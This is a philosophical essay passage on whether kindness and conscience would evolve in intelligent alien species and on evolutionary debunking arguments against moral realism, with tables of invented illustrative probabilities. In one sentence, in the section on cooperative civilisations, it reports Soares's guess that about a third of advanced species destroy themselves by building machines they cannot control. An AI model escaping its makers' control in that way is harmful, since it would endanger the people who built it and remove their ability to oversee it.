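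The real causes are probably a mixture of some that can replace one another and some that are required. Sympathy for friends, for children and for allies could partly replace one another as sources of wider concern, but the ability to want something for another's sake seems more like a requirement. If only 30 per cent of intelligent species had that ability, and the ten causes, each with a 0.74 chance of being present, added up in those species, about 29 per cent of all intelligent species would be at least half as kind as humans.

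### How much one example should change our minds

One example can settle a general question if we already know that the cases are alike. If a sample of pure copper melts at 1,085°C, we expect all pure copper to melt at that temperature. But if the first person we meet from a town is left-handed, we do not conclude that everyone there is, because we already know that people in a town vary.

A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a standard way to spread probability over every possible share of kind species, from none to all. The expected share is a/(a + b), and observing one kind species raises it to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). Here are three invented starting points.

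| Belief before considering humans | Distribution | Expected share before | Expected share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind species exist but are a small minority | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 9.5% |
| Almost no species are kind, or possibly almost all are | Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 52.5% |
| Every share is equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% |

Two people could therefore both start at 5 per cent, see the same evidence, and end up at 9.5 and 52.5 per cent. Someone with the Beta(1, 19) belief reasons as if she had already seen twenty species, one of them kind, so another example changes her estimate little. Someone with the Beta(0.05, 0.95) belief expects species to be much alike in kindness, as samples of copper are in melting point, so he learns a great deal about the rest from one example.

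Soares paraphrased Christiano as reasoning similarly that, having seen kindness once, we might start with about a 50 per cent chance of seeing it again. On this view, arguments about the peculiarities of human history could lower that to perhaps 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent, at least for very weak preferences. This is reasonable if we have no other information, but evidence that kindness towards outsiders varies a lot from species to species would weaken it.

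Closely related species can differ socially. Prairie and meadow voles differ in how much they console others, and bonobos and chimpanzees differ in how well they tolerate neighbours. Social dispositions therefore seem to vary much more than melting points, which counts against a large jump like the one from 5 to 52.5 per cent. But none of these animals has a human-level intellect, and intelligent species might resemble one another more than voles do.

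### Who asks the question

How we came by our one example also matters. The physicist Arthur Eddington described a man who studies sea life using a net with two-inch holes and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. His catch would look the same whether or not the sea held smaller fish.

Suppose that only kind species ever wonder how common kindness is. Every species that asks will then find that it is kind, whether kind species are one in two or one in a million. Human kindness would therefore be no evidence of how common kind species are, and both of the 5 per cent beliefs in the table would stay at 5 per cent.

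This effect is strong only if unkind species almost never ask. To see this, suppose we give equal odds to just two possibilities: half of intelligent species are kind, or only 1 per cent are. We then notice that our own species is kind.

| How often unkind species ask, compared with kind ones | Chance that half of species are kind |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 98% |
| A tenth as often | 91% |
| A hundredth as often | 66% |
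| Never | 50% |

Christiano thinks even unkind species would ask whether other species are kind. He considered the objection that people who expect kindness elsewhere resemble the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. That would be a good objection if we were asking whether aliens liked art, since we would have picked art because humans like it. Kindness is different because any species that might have to deal with something more powerful than itself has a selfish reason to wonder whether it would be spared. Kupperman's Throgs, who torture humans for fun, would have the same reason.

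Soares accepted this for simple kinds of kindness, such as granting wishes. He thought the objection still applied to caring for others in a way that humans would find sensible, because that care has to match a human idea of good care.

It is harder to generalize from human conscience than from human kindness. A species with no idea of right and wrong would be unlikely to ask whether morality was bound to evolve, so nearly everyone who asks will have a conscience. Our having one is evidence of how common conscience is if we treat humans as a random draw from all intelligent species, but almost no evidence if we treat them as a random draw from the species that study morality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this choice in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) as the problem of the reference class, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

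Some of them also hold that our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers like us. There would be 50 times as many kind species asking the question if half of all species were kind as there would be if 1 per cent were. On this view, the last figure in the table would therefore return to 98 per cent, even if unkind species never asked. But the same principle supports any theory on which the universe is full of creatures like us, and many philosophers regard that as a reason to reject the principle.

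### Do only cooperative civilisations last?

Even if kind species are rare among those that have just developed advanced technology, they might be common among those that have had it for a long time. In *Cosmos* (1980), the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation could survive for a very long time only if it had learned to live with itself and others. A species with nuclear weapons or something worse can destroy itself, and quarrelsome species seem more likely to do so.

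The effect could be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of species are cooperative when they first become able to destroy themselves. Suppose also that in each century after that, a cooperative species has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself and any other species has a 1 per cent chance.

| Time since species could destroy themselves | Cooperative share of survivors |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 12% |
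| 30,000 years | 44% |
| 100,000 years | 99.8% |

These invented figures assume the danger never falls. But a war on one planet cannot kill a species that lives on a thousand, so most of the risk might come early. Soares guessed that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves by building machines they cannot control. If that were the only danger, and every species it destroyed was uncooperative, the cooperative share would rise only from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

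A species could also survive without being kind. It might avoid civil war because one ruler controls the planet, or because its members belong to a single colony with few conflicts of interest. Soares thought a species with a hive mind would find it easier to develop dangerous technology safely, since it would have no rivals to race against. Fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided a nuclear war with each other. None of these ways of keeping the peace would protect a weaker species. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the groups that did best in war were generous to their own members and hostile to outsiders.

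Competition between civilisations might even favour aggressive ones. One reader of *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* took Hotz to believe that advanced civilisations have survived by destroying everyone else they met. If so, the oldest civilisations would be the most dangerous. There is no evidence that any such conflict has happened. Even without one, visitors could be unrepresentative, because species that like to expand are more likely to reach us than species that prefer to stay at home, however many of those there are.

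Wealth is a better reason to hope for mercy from an old civilisation. Leaving the Earth alone would be a large sacrifice for a species with only one other planet, but a tiny one for a species with a billion. A very rich species might therefore spare us if it cared about us even slightly. But wealth has had mixed effects on how humans treat weaker animals. Rich countries have created nature reserves, but their people also eat much more meat than people in poor countries.

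## What contingency would mean for moral truth

Darwin's remark that intelligent bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers alarmed some of his first readers. An anonymous critic in *The Edinburgh Review* warned in 1871 that if this view of right and wrong became popular, "the constitution of society would be destroyed". Frances Power Cobbe complained that Darwin's view reduced conscience to a prejudice of "this little world and its temporary inhabitants". Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, traces their distress to contingency, since if Darwin was right, people condemn killing a brother because they descend from apes and not from insects.

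Contingency is most troubling for moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. If they are right, a whole species can be mistaken about morality, as people once were about the age of the Earth. We then have to ask whether humans are mistaken in this way. An evolutionary debunking argument is meant to show that the origin of our moral beliefs gives us reason to doubt that they are knowledge. The beliefs need not be false for the argument to succeed. Someone who learns that a laboratory made up her blood test result no longer has a reason to believe it, even though it could be correct.

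The evolutionary origin of moral beliefs could cast doubt on them in two ways. Selection may have favoured the beliefs because they helped people reproduce, whether or not they were true. Evolution might also easily have produced different beliefs. Mogensen thinks that recent philosophers have concentrated on the first possibility and neglected the second. He illustrates the second with tail fins, which are vertical in fish and horizontal in whales, though neither works better in the sea. Whales have horizontal fins because their ancestors on land ran by flexing their spines up and down. He suspects that some human moral beliefs are also relics of our ancestry.

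### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the best-known debunking argument. It applies to all realism about value, including realism about what people have reason to do. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists believe in truths about value that do not depend on what anyone values, so they must say whether selection's influence had anything to do with those truths.
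3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably mistaken.
4. If it did, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could grasp those truths, and biology has a better explanation.
5. Realists therefore have no acceptable answer, and we should give up realism.

For the first step, Street notes that people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. People could in principle think that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, but creatures who thought so would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection shaped older inclinations, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these influence what people conclude when they reflect. She doesn't claim that people inherit the considered judgements themselves. Her imagined lions and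 colony-dwellers illustrate how different inclinations would lead to different conclusions.

She compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Suppose there were ten moral questions, each with two possible answers, and evolution settled each of our answers as if by tossing a coin. The chance of getting at least nine right would be about 1 in 93, and morality has far more than ten questions.

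A realist might answer that reason can correct selection's influence on our values. Street replies that people can test a value only against their other values, so if nearly all their values are unreliable, reflection is unreliable too. Similarly, a detective can catch a few liars by comparing witnesses' stories, but not if nearly every witness made up a story. Street's reply is a good one if selection's influence had nothing to do with moral truth.

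In the fourth step, Street responds to realists who say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. She quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that humans were selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. She objects that it is easy to see why noticing a predator helps an animal survive, but not why noticing a moral truth would. She proposes instead that moral judgements link situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the judgement was true.

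Street's explanation also covers judgements that most realists think are false. Humans readily believe that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. Selection could have favoured this belief for its effects, but a realist who thinks the belief is false can't say our ancestors held it because they had grasped the truth.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to a link between selection and moral truth all fail. Such a defence is easier to accept if moral truths concern something that obviously mattered to survival, such as cooperation, than if they are facts of a special kind that cause nothing.

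Other realists say that selection favoured general intelligence and that moral knowledge came as a by-product. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe this about impartial benevolence. Street thinks that a specialised ability to recognise moral truths could no more have arisen by accident than the human eye could. Astrophysics is a partial counterexample, because people can do it although selection never favoured it. But Street points out that it extends an ability to understand the physical world, which did help our ancestors survive. Realists still have to name the useful ability that moral knowledge extends. *Tracking the Moral Truth* argues that individuals could have evolved the ability to track moral truth even if selection itself did not track it.

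Street concludes that value depends on what creatures value. On one version of this view, a judgement is true for someone if they would still accept it after testing it against all their other values and the facts. People can then be wrong about many things, but it is no coincidence that their values fit the truth about value, because that truth depends on what they value. The view also implies that intelligent lions who still approved of killing cubs after full reflection would not be mistaken. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to look for a fault in Street's argument, though disliking the conclusion does not identify one.

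### Joyce's pill

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce argues that if moral judgement evolved because it helped people resist temptation, people would believe in right and wrong whether or not anything was right or wrong.

Joyce imagines a pill that makes whoever takes it believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you found out that your belief came from such a pill, you should stop trusting it until you had checked a history book, because you would have held it whatever happened at Waterloo. Joyce thinks natural selection may have acted like the pill. People may tend to see acts as forbidden or required because that tendency helped their ancestors reproduce.

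The argument casts doubt on only some of the beliefs that selection influenced. Joyce contrasts morality with simple arithmetic. If three lions are chasing you and two give up, it is dangerous to conclude that none is left. We have to assume that one plus two makes three to explain why a sense of number helped our ancestors, but we can explain why feeling guilty helped them without assuming that anyone had done wrong. Joyce therefore recommends withholding belief about morality until we find independent evidence for it, whereas Street would keep most moral beliefs and reject only the realist's account of them.

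Mogensen objects that this argument confuses ultimate and proximate explanations. Selection may explain, without reference to any theorem, why humans can do mathematics, yet a mathematician may believe a theorem because she has followed the proof. Similarly, an evolutionary explanation of why we can make moral judgements does not settle why a particular person believes that slavery is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may believe in equal human dignity because they have grasped that humans have it. This is a fair objection to treating an evolutionary explanation as complete, but we know what following a proof involves, while realists disagree about what grasping a moral truth would involve.

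*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary hypotheses behind Street's and Joyce's arguments are credible. Joyce's argument depends on natural selection having given us moral beliefs, which it did not do if Machery is right that morality is a historical invention. Street's argument is less vulnerable because she says it would work with any strong influence on our values that had nothing to do with moral truth, so custom and upbringing could replace natural selection in her dilemma.

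### Which argument depends on contingency?

Joyce argues that our moral beliefs are unjustified if evolution would have given them to us whether or not they were true, and he compares this to learning that a pill caused one of your beliefs. Even if biologists proved that every intelligent social species would end up with human moral beliefs, this would not answer his argument, because a belief caused by such a pill is no more trustworthy when every species has taken it.

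Most of Street's argument would also survive. She compares human values with all logically possible values, including ones that evolution could never produce. A realist would still have to explain why the only values evolution could produce happened to be the correct ones. But Street could no longer use her imagined species to illustrate the first step of her argument, and realists would have a new reply based on how secure our beliefs are.

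So neither argument strictly requires contingency, though contingency makes Street's more persuasive. Only a third argument needs contingency, Mogensen's own, which concerns disagreement with creatures that never evolved.

### If survival is good

David Enoch accepts that moral truths cause nothing, but he thinks realists can still explain why our beliefs match them. Two clocks can show the same time although neither affects the other, because one person set both. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he looks for a third factor that could connect moral beliefs with moral truths in this way.

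Enoch's third factor is that survival, or whatever else selection promotes, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children. If survival is good, acting on such beliefs tends to do some good, so many of them will be roughly true. Reflection can then correct some of the rest. Enoch admits that a little luck remains, since selection happened to promote something good.

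The best objection to Enoch is that he assumes part of what is in doubt. Selection would have made us think survival good whether or not it was, so we can't use that belief to show that selection made our beliefs reliable. Katia Vavova (2014) replies that if we may not assume anything about what is good, we can't show that our beliefs are probably wrong either, because we have nothing to compare them with. We can't prove that our eyes are reliable without using our senses, and few people distrust their eyes for that reason.

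Her reply works against someone who claims to have proved that we are mostly mistaken, but another species could defend itself the same way. Intelligent animals living in colonies could say that the growth of the colony is good, that selection led them to value it, and that they are therefore good judges of value. If their code required killing healthy members whom the colony no longer needed, they and we could not both be right about those killings. Enoch's account shows how a realist's beliefs can fit together, but it gives someone who already doubts human morality no reason to prefer our morality to theirs.

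### Rules that are part of the idea of morality

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau proposed another reply in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014). They think some moral claims are true because of the concepts involved, much as "bachelors are unmarried" is. Two examples are that it is wrong, other things being equal, to slaughter people for fun, and that there is some reason to help a person in distress when helping is easy and requires little sacrifice. They call these claims fixed points and think they hold for any creatures roughly like humans in a world roughly like ours.

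If they are right, anyone who fully understands the idea of wrongness can work out, without luck, that recreational slaughter is wrong. A species that denied this would either misunderstand the idea or be talking about something else.

But a definition cannot settle how anyone should live. Suppose the Throgs, who enjoy watching humans being flayed, agree that flaying us is "wrong" in the human sense of the word. They might add that they live by what is "throg-right", which includes flaying humans. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could correctly say that the Throgs have no morality, but they would still have to show that the Throgs have more reason to follow our morality than to do what is throg-right. A conceptual truth can also describe something that doesn't exist. For example, having magical powers is part of the concept of a witch, even though there are no witches.

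*Reason monolithism (2023)* finds a related difficulty in T. M. Scanlon's realism. Scanlon thinks that claims about reasons are judged by the standards of their own subject, as mathematical claims are, so natural selection need not have tracked anything outside that subject. The paper accepts that this view escapes Street's original dilemma but argues that another version applies. Contingency would matter to such a view because, if another species reasoned carefully by different standards, Scanlon would have to explain why ours are the right ones for deciding what to do.

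### Could we easily have been wrong?

In a series of papers and in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Justin Clarke-Doane argues that the important question is whether we could easily have had false moral beliefs. Philosophers call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. A belief based on a thermometer that often sticks is not safe, even if the reading happens to be correct.

A belief can fail to be safe because the facts could easily have been different. Someone who guesses correctly that a tossed coin has landed heads could easily have been wrong, because the coin might have landed tails. But realists usually think that basic moral truths could not have been different. If torturing people for fun is wrong, it would have been wrong in any history of the world. On this view, our basic moral beliefs can fail to be safe only because we might easily have believed something else.

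Likely convergence therefore helps the realist. If nearly any species like ours would condemn cheating the companions it depends on, we could not easily have approved of it, so our belief that it is wrong is safe if true. Contingency weakens the realist's case. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives but treat their neighbours very differently, so human beliefs about outsiders might easily have been different too. Street's examples do little harm to realism unless such species could have evolved through a fairly small change in our history.

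Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras defend a more general principle in *Modal Security* (2021). They hold that evidence that undermines a belief, without giving any direct reason to think it false, must give us reason to doubt either that the belief is safe or that we would have given it up if it had been false. An evolutionary explanation might give us neither reason, and could even reassure us that our beliefs were almost inevitable.

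Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke (2020) object that we should also give up a belief if we learn that it has no suitable connection with the facts. Suppose everyone in a village is bound to grow up believing that a particular enormous number is prime, because their ancestors admired how it looked on the page. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, and the villagers could not easily have believed otherwise, so their belief is as safe as any belief could be. But a villager who learned that nobody had ever tested the number should stop trusting the belief until someone did.

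This example favours Korman and Locke, because being bound to believe something is different from having a good reason to believe it. Clarke-Doane's argument works better against someone who worries only that evolution might have gone differently. If evolution was likely to produce our beliefs, that worry largely disappears, but Joyce's remains.

### Would convergence support realism?

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, try to answer Joyce's worry by saying what moral truths are and why it was useful to know them. They identify moral truths with facts about cooperation. People who live together do better under some rules than others, and which rules are better does not depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, a moral truth is a rule that belongs to a nearly ideal set of rules. Such a set would produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough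 to keep the arrangement stable.

People who could recognise such rules made better partners and had fewer damaging quarrels, so selection favoured recognising them. Selection can then explain the connection between moral belief and moral truth, as it explains the connection between hunger and food.

Sterelny and Fraser claim to vindicate only part of morality, because some norms merely coordinate people and others mark who belongs to the group. Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking to traditional astronomy. Sailors wrongly believed that the stars circled the Earth, but they navigated well because they were right about the stars' positions.

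Contingency is less threatening to moral truth if the best rules for a group depend on its size and way of life. A species that lives in colonies could then follow different rules from ours without either species being mistaken.

Street asks realists of this kind how they know that the moral facts are about cooperation rather than honour or the survival of the species. She argues that they can decide only by consulting their values, which natural selection influenced. If the Throgs identified morality with what is good for Throgs, we would need some further reason to say that they had chosen the wrong facts.

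Cooperation also seems to leave out part of what we ordinarily mean by morality. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the most warlike groups were full of people who were generous to each other. In O'Connor's models, an arrangement that gives one group two thirds of whatever is being divided is stable and wastes nothing. Sterelny and Fraser require a suitable distribution of the gains, and argue that fairness is usually good enough for everyone even when an unfair rule would suit some people better. But that argument gives a powerful species little reason to be fair to one it doesn't need.

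Even if distant civilisations all condemned cheating a partner, their agreement might not be evidence for moral realism. A realist could argue that they had all discovered the same truth, but a critic can answer that they condemn cheating because they all faced the same problem, just as sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both swim.

Invented figures can illustrate how much the critic's answer matters. Suppose you think moral truths that intelligent creatures can discover are as likely to exist as not, and you then learn that another species agrees with us about a rule.

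| Rule that the other species shares with us | Chance of agreement if there are such truths | Chance of agreement if there are none | Chance that there are such truths, after learning of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not cheat your partners | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Help strangers who can never repay you | 50% | 5% | 91% |

If separately evolved species agreed that cheating is wrong, that would be almost no evidence of moral truth, because we would expect them to agree whether they had recognized a moral truth or selection had simply favored that attitude. Agreement that powerless strangers should be helped would be much stronger evidence, since selection gives little reason to expect it.

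The 5 per cent may be too low, though. A species could extend its sympathy to strangers because it liked simple principles, as Yudkowsky suggested Gandhi did. If that made agreement 25 per cent likely without any moral truths, the last figure in the table would fall to 67 per cent. The teachings of Mozi and the Stoics can't replace evidence from another species, since both came from people with the same kind of brain.

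The kind of convergence that evolutionary theory best supports is also the weakest evidence for moral realism. If other species did not share our concern for strangers, that would not refute realism, because they might have failed to notice a moral truth.

### Nagel's reversal

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees with Street that realism about value does not fit a purely Darwinian account of our values. But unlike Street, he keeps realism and concludes that the Darwinian account must be incomplete, because he is more certain that pain is really bad than that ordinary selection can explain how we came to judge it bad.

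Nagel thinks it would be too great a coincidence if selection for reproductive success alone had produced creatures that respond to real value. He suggests that nature may have laws that favour the development of life, then consciousness, and eventually beings that can recognise what is good. He does not mean that anyone designed these laws. If they exist, it is no surprise that creatures with a conscience evolved, and we might find others elsewhere.

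In his review *Remarkable Facts* (2012), Elliott Sober replies that an event can be remarkable without having been likely. Conscience, like the result of a lottery draw, could have an ordinary explanation at every step and still have been very unlikely, so biologists don't need an extra law that makes it probable.

This is a good answer to the idea that conscience must have been likely because it is important. But it doesn't explain why our moral beliefs would match independent truths, which is the rest of Nagel's worry. A naturalist, who thinks that the sciences can in principle explain everything about us, can follow Street and deny that there are independent truths to match. Or she can keep realism and use a reply such as Sterelny and Fraser's.

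Street also disputes Nagel's favourite example, pain. Patients on certain drugs sometimes report that they feel the same pain as before but that it no longer bothers them. If such a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be odd to insist he was mistaken. If we say instead that a sensation counts as pain only when the creature dislikes it, then its badness depends on that dislike, which is an attitude.

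A realist can accept this more easily than Street allows. Disliking a burn is different from judging that burns are bad, and a newborn baby dislikes pain without having any opinion about value. It could be true that what a baby can't bear is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. This truth would depend on some of what creatures feel, but not on people's judgements.

Nagel's proposal is harder to test than the theories it would supplement, because he does not specify how strong the tendency towards value is or how long it takes to have an effect. The lack of any known conscience outside our own species is compatible with either a weak tendency or no tendency at all.

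### Disagreement with creatures that never evolved

People often feel uneasy when they learn that they would have held a different belief if they had grown up somewhere else. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined identical twins separated at birth, one raised as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would probably have had her sister's religion if she had grown up in her sister's home. *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Mogensen, 2016) argues that if such a discovery gives us reason to doubt our beliefs, it does so because disagreement gives us reason to doubt them.

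Mogensen argues in his thesis that this can apply to intelligent bees even though none exist to disagree with us. He adapts an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at dinner with seventeen experts in mental arithmetic, and you work out that each person owes $43. All the experts say $45, so you should doubt your answer. Now suppose you had foreseen their answer and used a ray gun to make them agree with you before they worked it out. Nobody at the table would disagree with you, but you would have no more reason for confidence than when they all said $45.

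Mogensen concludes that possible disagreement matters as much as actual disagreement if only an irrelevant accident kept the people who would have disagreed with us from existing. He thinks the evolution of humans instead of some other moral species was such an accident.

How much a disagreement should lower our confidence also depends on its cause. If a father says that his daughter is a brilliant violinist, we can discount his opinion because he is biased. But if intelligent lions disagreed with us about morality only because they had different ancestors, we could not accuse them of a bias that we lacked. Mogensen argues that we should then become less confident in our moral views. We trust our own moral intuitions before we have any proof that they are reliable, and the fact that they are ours doesn't seem a good enough reason to deny others' intuitions the same initial trust.

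Ralph Wedgwood (2010) rejects this kind of equality. He thinks another person's belief gives us a reason to change our minds only if we have evidence that the person is reliable. This seems especially sensible with aliens, since we know nothing about how well they judge. But the aliens would know as little about us, and a realist who takes Street's argument seriously can't assume humans are the better judges.

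Mogensen distinguishes disagreement that an accident prevented from disagreement that is merely possible, so even if he is right, not every imaginable species should make us doubt our moral beliefs. A species that thought it right to cheat every companion gives us little reason for doubt, because its members could hardly stay together long enough to develop a language. A species that saw nothing wrong with sex between siblings is much more plausible. If an intelligent species could share fig wasps' habit of mating with siblings, people who think incest is wrong in itself, and not just harmful to children, should be less sure of it.

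The same reasoning applies to concern for strangers, because a species that felt none seems likely enough. But many humans doubt that they owe distant strangers very much, so anyone who thinks we owe them a lot already faces this disagreement from other humans. A species that had never considered the question would not add to the disagreement, because it would have no opinion.
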